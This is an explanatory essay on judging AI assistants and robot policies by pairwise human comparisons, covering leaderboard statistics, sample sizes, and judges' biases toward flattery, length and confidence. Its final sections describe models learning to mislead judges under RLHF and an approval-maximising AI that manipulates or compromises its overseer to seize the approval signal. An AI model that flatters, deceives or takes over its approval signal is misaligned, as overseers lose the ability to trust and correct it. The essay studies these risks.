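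Whole conversations are the better test for someone choosing an assistant to use from the start. Next responses are more relevant when a policy will take over partway through, as when a writing tool continues a person's draft. They also take less effort to judge, which probably explains much of their appeal.

### Can the ranking depend on the input?

We could avoid choosing one distribution for everyone by ranking the policies separately on each topic. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users select topics from the Arena data and set each topic's weight. A company making a tutoring app could drop the software questions and give more weight to explanations for teenagers.

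Narrow topics can get too few votes for a stable ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.6% of Arena prompts are about SQL, a language for searching databases. It estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000–5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total.

One method trains a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley–Terry score for every assistant on that prompt, using up to 1.5 million votes on 130 assistants. Because the model learns from similar prompts, it can rank the assistants on a prompt that nobody has voted on. For a company's own mix of prompts, the method predicts the win rates on each prompt, averages them, and fits one set of scores to the averages. In two test categories, 100–250 prompts were enough to get close to the best ranking the data allowed.

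The method predicted voters' choices much better than the ordinary leaderboard on 41,507 votes kept out of training. It improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on treating every outcome as equally likely.

Frick and colleagues also used the predictions to send each prompt to the assistant with the highest predicted score. On Chatbot Arena, the best version of this router scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the best single assistant available to it. A lead of 25 points on the site's scale means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. In the weakest category, the lead was 51 points. The gain comes from sending each question to the assistant that answers it best, as in the earlier example with eggs, notes and medicines.

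The router also outscored every individual model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, so its advantage isn't limited to pleasing Arena voters. Its scores are still predictions of what those voters would prefer. A hospital could use it to rank models on its own questions, but the ranking wouldn't necessarily reflect what its doctors think of the answers.

Separate rankings can also look more certain than they are. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) lets each model's score depend on tags such as "code" and "creativity". Among ten models, Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and the data clearly supported both positions. Qwen-Max fell from second to ninth. But many other differences were too uncertain to settle. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first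 on problem-solving prompts, but its 95% interval ran from first to eighth place. The method also assumes that the effects of tags add up, which may not hold for every combination.

Atreya and colleagues use differences between tasks for another purpose, to improve a single overall ranking of robot policies. Their model sorts tasks into types, each with its own difficulty, and allows a policy to be unusually good or bad at a type. It infers all this from the evaluators' preferences, without labels for the tasks. The probability that A beats B is then:

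the sum, over task types t, of (frequency of t) × (chance that A succeeds on t) × (chance that B fails on t)

The formula makes each chance a logistic function of the policy's ability on that type minus the type's difficulty, and calling this the chance that the policy "succeeds" is an interpretation. If A succeeds 98% of the time on an easy type and B 96%, A succeeds where B fails in only about 4% of comparisons. If the rates on a harder type are 70% and 40%, A does so in 42% of comparisons. A plain Bradley–Terry model treats such differences between tasks as noise.

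The task-aware model came closer to the reference ranking than either plain Bradley–Terry or Elo, a rating system from chess. RoboArena's rankings were good after about 100 comparisons. But a single overall ranking depends on the tasks that evaluators at seven universities happened to choose, so a laundry company might need a different ranking.

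## How is the comparison measured, and how many judgments does it take?

A study covers only a small sample of the inputs, outputs and judges that a win rate averages over. Suppose a company can pay for 400 judgments to find out whether assistant A is better than assistant B for its customers. It needs a procedure whose result differs from the true win rate only by chance, and an estimate of how large that difference is likely to be.

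### Running the study

The company should settle the wording of the question before anyone sees a result, because "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer is more accurate?" can produce different winners. It also has to decide which replies raters can give. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training with human feedback, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice.

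*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a study in which annotators chose from five options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Strong and slight preferences counted equally as wins. Using the full scale didn't change the ranking of the models, but the extra options helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

Next, the company draws 400 inputs at random from its chosen distribution and has each assistant answer every one. The assistants should run with the same settings that customers will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against making the results less noisy by lowering a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and may only turn variation between answers into variation between questions.

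Judges shouldn't know which assistant wrote which answer. Removing the names isn't always enough. Lambert notes that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Showing both finished answers at once hides the difference in speed. A company that wants speed to count can leave it visible, but it is then comparing whole products, not just their answers.

The order of the answers should be random for each input. If judges with no real preference choose the left-hand answer 60% of the time, an assistant that always appears on the left would beat an exact copy of itself 60% of the time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small check in which three annotators compared a model's answers from before and after training, in random order and without knowing which version had produced which.

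The same precautions work for robots. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, showed people pairs of videos in which two policies attempted the same simulated task from identical starting conditions. They also asked people to explain each choice in writing, and found that this made the judgments more accurate.

A company can test its procedure by comparing an assistant with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, on two samples from the same model. If one copy won 60% of 400 comparisons, something other than answer quality, such as order or formatting, would almost certainly be affecting the result.

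### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose A wins 220 of the 400 comparisons and loses 180, with no ties. Its estimated win rate is 55%. If the comparisons are independent, the usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.049

The interval runs from about 50.1% to 59.9%. The company has some evidence that A is better, but the true lead could be tiny or substantial.

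Ties make the interval a little narrower. If A wins 180 comparisons, loses 140 and ties 80, its estimated win rate is still 55%, but the interval shrinks to 50.6–59.4%, because a tie counts as one half, which is closer to the average than a win or a loss. Leaving out the ties gives 180 wins in 320, or 56%, which measures how often A wins when the judge has a preference. Readers of a published win rate therefore need to know whether and how ties were counted.

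It is better to choose the number of comparisons before starting. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good assistants, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate that differs from one half by d. The number of comparisons it needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a single win or loss between evenly matched assistants.

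| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 49 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons needed. With 400 comparisons, the company has only about a 52% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Cohere's evaluations used 800 samples, about enough to detect that rate reliably. The before-and-after check described above used 150 pairs, which can reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more. The paper presents this check as supporting evidence and does not claim statistical power for it.

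The company also shouldn't check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as they look convincing. If it tests for a difference after every 100 comparisons, the chance of a false alarm at some point in the study rises from 5% to about 13%.

### Are ten judges on one input as good as ten inputs?

The company could collect its 400 judgments on 400 inputs with one judge each, or on 40 inputs with ten judges each. The second plan gives much less information. If B's answer to the question about medicines contains an obvious mistake, nearly all ten judges will choose A's answer, and the last nine will add little to what the first showed.

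Let n be the number of inputs and m the number of judges for each. Two kinds of variation matter. The between-input variance, τ², measures how much the chance of a judge preferring A changes from one input to another. The within-input variance, ω², measures how much judgments of the same pair of answers vary, averaged over inputs. The variance of the estimated win rate is then

(τ² + ω²/m) / n

More judges reduce only the second part, while more inputs reduce both.

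Miller derives the equivalent formula for models that answer the same question several times, and his example also applies to judges. Suppose the chance of a judge preferring A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across inputs. Then τ² is 1/12 and ω² is 1/6. Adding a second judge to every input reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of inputs halves it. Even an unlimited number of judges per input would reduce the variance by at most two thirds.

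Under these assumptions, 40 inputs with ten judges each give a standard error of 5 points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 inputs with one judge each, so the 400 judgments on 40 inputs are only as precise as 100 independent ones. The assumptions are fairly realistic. They imply that two judges of the same pair would agree 67% of the time, and *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) reports agreement of about 70% between annotators, although its annotators could also declare a tie.

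For a fixed number of judgments, one judge per input is always best by this formula. Extra judges become worthwhile when inputs are expensive. If preparing an input and its two outputs costs c, and each judgment costs d, the best number of judges per input is about

m = √((ω²/τ²) × (c/d))

In Miller's example, ω²/τ² is 2. If setting up and filming two robots' attempts takes eight times as long as watching the videos, each pair of videos should have four judges. A company with a large log of customers' questions can get a new input with almost no effort, so it should use one judge per input.

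*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) seems to give the opposite advice, that collecting more responses per item is an efficient way to reach statistical significance. But it recommends this together with measures that are sensitive to the whole distribution of responses, and one judge per item can't show how opinion on that item divides. The company needs only the average, so new inputs are still the better choice under the formula.

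When a study has several judgments per input, the easiest way to get the right confidence interval is to average the judgments on each input and treat the averages as the data. With 40 inputs and 10 judgments on each, that gives 40 data points rather than 400. Another way is to resample whole inputs, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with groups of paraphrased questions.

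Ignoring such groups can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that treated every question as independent. The problem barely arises in public votes on Chatbot Arena. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that, for model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once per pair.

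Judgments by one person are not independent either. Suppose the rate at which judges prefer A varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If four judges split the work, the choice of judges alone contributes a standard error of 5 points, however many inputs they see. With 65 judges, roughly the number in one of Cohere's evaluations, it contributes about 1.2 points.

The assistants' randomness is another source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many automatically graded tests and found that the noise from a model varying its answers to the same question was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. If human comparisons behave similarly, a company that reuses an input should generate new answers instead of showing the old pair to another judge.

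Wang and Miller both recommend testing models on the same questions, so that nobody mistakes a difference in difficulty for a difference in quality. A side-by-side comparison does this automatically. A company that compares A and B each against an anchor has to use the same inputs for both. With 400 inputs and win rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference between A's and B's win rates is about 6.9 points if the inputs are separate. It falls to 4.9 points if the inputs are shared and the two assistants' results have a correlation of 0.5.

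### How do many comparisons become one ranking?

With ten assistants there are 45 pairs, and a study may have few comparisons for some of them. Researchers usually combine the results by fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each policy. They choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice, this means maximising

the sum, over all comparisons, of log P(the winner beats the loser)

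where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. A computer can start with equal scores, raise the score of any policy that won more often than the scores predict, lower the others, and repeat until the predicted totals match the actual ones.

Suppose three policies each meet 100 times. A beats B 60 times and C 65 times, and B beats C 70 times. The best fit puts A 0.84 above C and B 0.63 above C:

| Pair | Recorded win rate | Fitted win rate |
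|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 55% |
| A against C | 65% | 70% |
| B against C | 70% | 65% |

The fit reproduces every total but misses each pair's win rate by 5 points. Some of that error could be chance, but if the true win rates match the recorded ones, collecting more votes won't remove it. Someone choosing between B and C should then use the direct comparisons between them and ignore the scores.

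The formula does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena gives each win or loss the weight of two comparisons and treats a tie as one win and one loss. Jangir and colleagues recorded ties between robots but left them out of the fit.

Some comparison records don't produce usable scores. A policy that has won every comparison gets an infinite score, because a higher score always makes its record more probable. Two groups of policies with no comparisons between them have no common scale. The scores are finite and comparable only if every way of dividing the policies into two groups gives each group at least one win over the other, counting a tie as a win for both.

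Elo ratings use essentially the same formula but update the scores after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In the Elo update, the result is 1 for a win, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose two policies start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. B's win is then slightly unexpected, so B gains 17.5 points and finishes about 3 points ahead. Fitting all the votes together would correctly give a tie. Elo gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense for chess players because their skill changes, but an unchanging AI policy's early results are as informative as its late ones.

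If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, uneven pairings mainly make the scores less precise for policies with few comparisons. If the model is wrong, the pairings can decide the ranking. In the earlier cycle, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%. Even if judges' preferences stay the same, any of the three policies can come first, depending on which pair a website leaves out. If it never compares B with C, the fitted order is C, A, B. If it never compares C with A, the order is A, B, C, and if it never compares A with B, the order is B, C, A.

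Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of fitted scores by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the recorded votes with replacement and refitting the scores. Jangir and colleagues used a "sandwich" estimator, which can give valid intervals even when the model is only an approximation. Such an interval shows how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but those scores may still predict votes on individual pairs poorly.

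Wang also points out that a single error bar for each model can't describe every comparison. Two nearly identical models may be easy to tell apart even if both have wide intervals, because they share most of the noise. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the two models being compared.

How many raters a ranking needs depends partly on how stability is defined. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, counted a ranking as stable if its correlation with the ranking from all the data was at least 0.95. Ranking five systems took about 200 raters, but ranking seven took only about 100. This may be partly because swapping two adjacent systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 among five systems but only to 0.96 among seven, so only the ranking of seven can contain such a swap and still count as stable.

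### How few votes can change a ranking?

Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Checking every set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted all the scores. The refitting confirms every ranking change they report, but the search can miss other small sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

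The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A surprising result affects a Bradley–Terry fit more than an expected one. A loss by a model with a predicted 95% chance of winning falls 0.95 short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. The voters may have been careless, or the weaker models may have given better answers to those prompts.

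| Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing the most influential votes is a much harsher test than drawing a new random sample, and any narrow lead will fail it, so these figures don't show that the rankings are worthless. In the company's study, A has 40 more wins than B, so removing 40 of A's wins, or 10% of the data, would produce a tie. If A had instead won 51% of 10,000 comparisons, the evidence for its lead would be about as strong, but removing 2% of the data would be enough to produce a tie.

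Two votes out of 57,477 is so few that it is sensible to conclude the data hadn't separated the two GPT-4 versions. A leaderboard that showed them as tied would have been more accurate. Bootstrap intervals don't fully solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues found cases where a model held sole first place by that method but lost it after they removed a small share of the votes.

MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because of its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it also compares only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart, so the questions and judges may be only part of the reason.

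They recommend asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that don't help distinguish models. But if a quarter of customers' requests are so easy that every assistant handles them equally well, filtering those out exaggerates how often customers would notice a difference.

### Why does the winner look better than it is?

Suppose the company tests ten versions of its assistant, each in 400 separate comparisons with the current one, and picks the version with the highest win rate. If all ten are exactly as good as the current assistant, each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate of 50%. The chosen version will therefore appear to win about 53.8% of the time. There is also a 22% chance that at least one version will appear significantly better by the usual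 test.

This selection error occurs even when each result is right on average, because the company has chosen the one most likely to have been lucky. When the versions do differ in quality, the best result is still too high on average, though usually by less.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on fresh inputs and report only the second result. If the version is only as good as the current assistant, its expected win rate in the second test is 50%, no matter how many candidates the company tried. Generating new answers to the original inputs would be a weaker test, since the version may have won because those inputs suited it. Combining the two results would bring back part of the error.

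Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, tests every pair of models and corrects for the number of tests. One of its options, Holm's procedure, sorts the pairs by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. With 45 pairs and a 5% error rate, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. The first pair would need a win rate of about 58% in 400 comparisons, instead of the 55% needed for a single test.

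Correcting for multiple comparisons limits false claims that one version is better than another, but it doesn't make the winner's estimated lead accurate. Testing the winner again with new judgments does, and this is usually the better use of money for a company that only wants to know whether to release one version.

### Can old comparisons test a new policy?

Human judgments are expensive, so it would help if the company could reuse them. Suppose it has recorded comparisons between A and an anchor. On one question, A gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time. Judges prefer the short answer to the anchor's answer 50% of the time, and the long one 70% of the time. A new policy, C, gives the same two answers with the probabilities reversed.

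We can estimate C's win rate by giving each old result a weight:

weight = C's probability of giving the answer / A's probability of giving it

Short answers get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and long ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 50% + 0.2 × 4 × 70% = 66%, which is the correct win rate for C.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on the few long answers in the record. By the standard measure, effective sample size, 400 old comparisons are only as informative as about 123 new ones. If A had never given a long answer, weighting could not be used to estimate how judges would react to one. The old policy must sometimes produce everything the new policy would, a requirement called overlap. The inputs, the judges and the anchor must also represent the comparison the company now cares about.

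For text, the weights are usually hard to calculate, because a company that rents a model often can't see the probability of a complete answer. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that avoids this problem when the new policy is best-of-N, a common kind. A best-of-N policy generates N answers with the old model and returns the one that an automatic scorer rates highest.

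The weight of an old answer then depends only on its rank. Let F be the chance that the old model's next answer to the same question would get a lower rating. If no exact answer is likely to appear twice, the weight is approximately

N × F^(N − 1)

With N = 4, an answer rated higher than half of the others gets a weight of 0.5, and one rated higher than nearly all of them gets a weight close to 4. The weight never exceeds N. The company can estimate F by generating more answers and running the scorer on them, without asking anyone to judge them.

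Schweisthal and colleagues combine the weights with a second model that predicts the outcome of each answer. They average its predictions for the answers the new policy would give, then add the weighted average of its errors on the recorded answers. This correction removes, on average, the bias caused by bad predictions. When the predictions are good, the errors are small and the estimate is less noisy than weighting alone.

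The tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three language models and two scorers. For each of 3,973 problems, the method used one recorded answer, marked correct or incorrect. As N grew, the overlap fell sharply. At N = 256, the effective sample size was about 25, and the method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 75–90% of the time. Intervals from weighting alone contained it 92–95% of the time but were more than 60 percentage points wide. For N = 4 and above, intervals based on the predictions alone never contained it.

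Choosing N from these estimates reintroduces the selection error. For one model with a weak scorer, the best choice was N = 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy made the model worse in 73% of trials. Schweisthal and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which keeps N at 1 unless a lower bound on the improvement, adjusted for the number of options, is above zero. This rule reduced the share of harmful choices to 14%.

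The outcome in these tests was whether an answer was correct, but the same algebra works if a win over the anchor counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. Human judgments are noisier than an answer key, so the loss of precision could matter even more. Old comparisons seem most useful for ruling out weak candidates, so that the company can save new judgments for the policy it intends to release.

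## When do people prefer the worse output?

Collecting more judgments reduces random error, but it doesn't help when judges keep making the same mistake. Suppose assistant A writes long answers and gets 80% of questions right, while assistant B writes short answers and gets 90% right. Judges notice only a quarter of the wrong answers. When they notice that just one of the two answers is wrong, they pick the other. Otherwise they pick the longer answer 60% of the time.

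If the assistants' errors are independent, A wins 58% of the comparisons. The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 63% after 400 comparisons, and from 57% to 59% after 10,000. The extra data only makes the company more confident in releasing the less accurate assistant.

Judges who noticed every error and didn't care about length would give A a win rate of 45%. If these judges also pressed the wrong button at random in a fifth of the comparisons, A's win rate would be 47%. B would still win, although the company would need nearly three times as many comparisons to detect its lead. Random slips like these can only move a win rate towards 50%, whereas a shared liking for long answers can move it past 50%.

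The Bradley–Terry model treats every departure from its scores as chance, so fitting it to these votes would give A the higher score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to all models that treat people as rational apart from random noise. Real choices depart from rationality in consistent directions, for example when the framing of a question changes the answer.

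### Flattery

People often rate an answer more highly when it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat with a flattering or unflattering model.

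| Effect of flattery, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and said they were more likely to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

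Each participant saw only one kind of response, so the experiments measured ratings rather than head-to-head wins. Side by side, flattery might be easier to spot, or the critical reply might seem harsher. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was at fault, and someone who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people prefer worse advice, since forum users had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

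Warning judges about flattery may not stop it from influencing them. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford Report (2026) that users know models flatter them. But participants rated flattering and unflattering responses as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). In one experiment, people who believed an AI system wrote a reply trusted it less than people who believed a human wrote it, but flattery influenced both groups to a similar degree.

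Flattery is also common in real products. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because the model flattered users. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Length can sway experts as much as anyone else. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal documents at three levels of quality, set by instructions in the prompt. Practising lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 67% of comparisons, but it was also the longer document in 99.3% of them.

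The researchers therefore replaced the weaker document in some pairs with a new version longer than the "excellent" one. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on these altered pairs. They preferred the excellent document only 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

Yang and colleagues split the original lead into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

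before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

About two thirds of the original lead was associated with length (L is 13.3 points and Q, the remainder, is 7.0). The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so Q could be very small. Some of L may still be a response to quality, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

This result also weakens one argument for comparing outputs instead of scoring them. The same lawyers recovered the intended order 67% of the time by comparing documents and 54% of the time by scoring them against a detailed checklist, and comparing took less than half as long. But if the lawyers favor longer documents when they compare, and the better documents are nearly always longer, part of that advantage comes from how the researchers made the documents.

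Formatting has a smaller but measurable association with winning. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

| Feature | On its own | Adjusting for other formatting | Adjusting for length and language too |
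|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The estimates shrink because long answers tend to have bold text, headers and lists together, so it is hard to tell which of these features voters like. In an otherwise even contest, an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. Length was associated with an 8.3% increase in the odds, and a more varied vocabulary with a 16.8% increase. These are associations in ordinary votes, so answers with more bold text may have won because they were better.

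An older experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, suggests that people miss more mistakes when an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They judged that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

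Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which alone doesn't show a bias because good answers may deserve to sound confident. The missed errors are stronger evidence of one. The later work on flattery found a related problem that fact-checking can't detect, because advice can endorse bad behaviour without making a false statement.

### Can we subtract the effect of style?

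The usual adjustment adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

Each γ is the estimated effect of one feature. The scores then describe how often each policy would win if both answers had the same style.

The model can separate a policy's score from its style only if the same policy gives answers that differ in style. In the opening example, suppose A's answer is sometimes the shorter one but just as accurate. Judges would then pick it 39.5% of the time (log-odds −0.43), compared with 58% (log-odds 0.32) when it is longer. If we code the length difference as +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, s(A) − s(B) is the midpoint of the two log-odds, about −0.05, and γ₁ is half the distance between them, about 0.38. With answers of equal length, A would win about 49% of the time,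 so B would rank first.

B's lead is still too small. Judges who caught every error and ignored length would have given A only 45%. The adjustment removes the effect of judges' preference for length but can't correct for the errors they missed.

*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena.ai, formerly called Chatbot Arena, has shown adjusted scores by default since May 2025. The size of the correction varies between groups of votes, so a site can't safely use another site's correction. Arena.ai's published coefficient for length was 0.249 in 2024, while the two stages of votes in *RSI Arena* gave 0.169, which was compatible with no effect, and 0.394.

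Someone also has to decide what counts as style. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' preferences, includes a term for whether an answer contains citations. But citations are useful to a doctor who wants to check an answer, so preferring an answer that has them isn't always only a matter of style.

Length raises the same difficulty. An extra sentence in an answer about medicines could be padding, or it could be a warning not to drink alcohol. The model estimates one average effect for length and subtracts it in both cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which two length corrections made models of human preference less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. The corrections therefore discarded some of what annotators wanted, although annotators may sometimes have been wrong to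 prefer it.

In the French votes, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the results with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings. That seems right, because the raw ranking is the better guide to what similar users will choose, and a large gap between the two shows that style could be responsible for a model's position. Neither ranking measures accuracy, so a company that wants to know which assistant is more accurate would need to check the answers directly.

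*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a controlled test to separate the effects of padding and useful content on AI judges. The test has two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer is mostly the original plus filler. In the second, the shorter answer has lost real content. A judge that favors length for its own sake will pick the longer answer in both, while one that favors completeness will pick it only in the second. Claude came closest to favoring completeness, with a slight preference against filler and 96% accuracy at picking the complete answer. Researchers would learn more about human judges' preference for length from the same test than from further regressions on existing votes.

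### What happens when approval becomes the target?

A judge's approval of an output reflects its quality plus some error. If we generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest approval, we select for high quality but also for errors that make an output look better than it is.

Suppose an output's quality and the judge's error vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If we keep the output with the highest approval out of 10, we should expect its quality to be 1.09 above average and the judge to overrate it by another 1.09. With 1,000 outputs, both figures rise to 2.29, so the chosen output is better, but the judge overrates it by more than twice as much.

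Quality can also fall as the judge chooses from more outputs. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a false argument so convincing that the judge prefers it to every honest answer. The judge will pick such an output about 0.1% of the time when choosing from 10 outputs, and 63% of the time when choosing from 10,000.

Retesting the winning policy on fresh inputs corrects for luck but not for people's preference for the worse output, because new judges will make the same mistake.

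Training on approval applies this selection pressure repeatedly. Meta trained Llama 2 on a large amount of human preference data, and Hosking and colleagues noticed that it sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They called this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on people's preferences. People had a few minutes to decide whether the answers were correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

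Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they describe their own evidence as partial. The argument that training can teach a model to mislead its judges doesn't depend on this experiment, but we can no longer learn much from it about how often ordinary training does so.

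Correcting one bias before training may not solve the problem either. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that such a correction shifts training pressure to other biases. A model that is no longer rewarded for writing more could still be rewarded for sounding confident or agreeing with the user.

### Christiano's defence of maximisation

Christiano considers the extreme version of this worry in *In defense of maximization*. He imagines an AI system that proposes actions to a human overseer. The system carries out most of them without review, but it chooses each one to get as much approval as possible if the overseer reviews it.

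People want a system that maximises approval to have good consequences, but approval is only a proxy for that. The two usually go together, but they seem especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The action with the highest approval might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or one that comes with a manipulative argument. In a more extreme case, merely viewing the proposal could compromise the overseer's computer and give the system control of the approval signal. Because the system maximises approval, it actively searches for such actions.

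Christiano thinks these concerns are probably not fatal. The overseer approves actions rather than consequences, so the system can't gain by bringing about a strange outcome that technically satisfies its goal. It would have to deceive or attack the overseer, which he considers a narrower and apparently easier problem. The overseer can also get help from other AI systems of similar power, for example by hearing two of them argue for different proposals. Slightly weaker systems can look for flaws in the approval process beforehand, which matters most for irreversible failures.

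Christiano's last suggestion is that the system take each internal step in a way the overseer would approve of, instead of searching for whatever would get the most approval. An overseer wouldn't approve of a step that looks for ways to fool them. The process has to end somewhere, but it could end in routines weaker than the overseer. He thinks the biggest open question is whether this internal arrangement is feasible, but he would still feel more comfortable with systems that don't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

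His answers are stronger against elaborate deception than against flattery. A flattering reply is itself the action the overseer approves of, so judging actions instead of consequences doesn't help. Another AI system could point out the flattery, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest people may like the reply anyway.

A single comparison of two finished assistants selects for human approval far less strongly than a system that searches for the most approved action. But if developers trained one of the assistants on the preferences of similar judges, that assistant has already had many chances to learn what those judges overlook. The final comparison should then include a measure that wasn't used in training, such as a fact check.

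### Are preferences the same as values?

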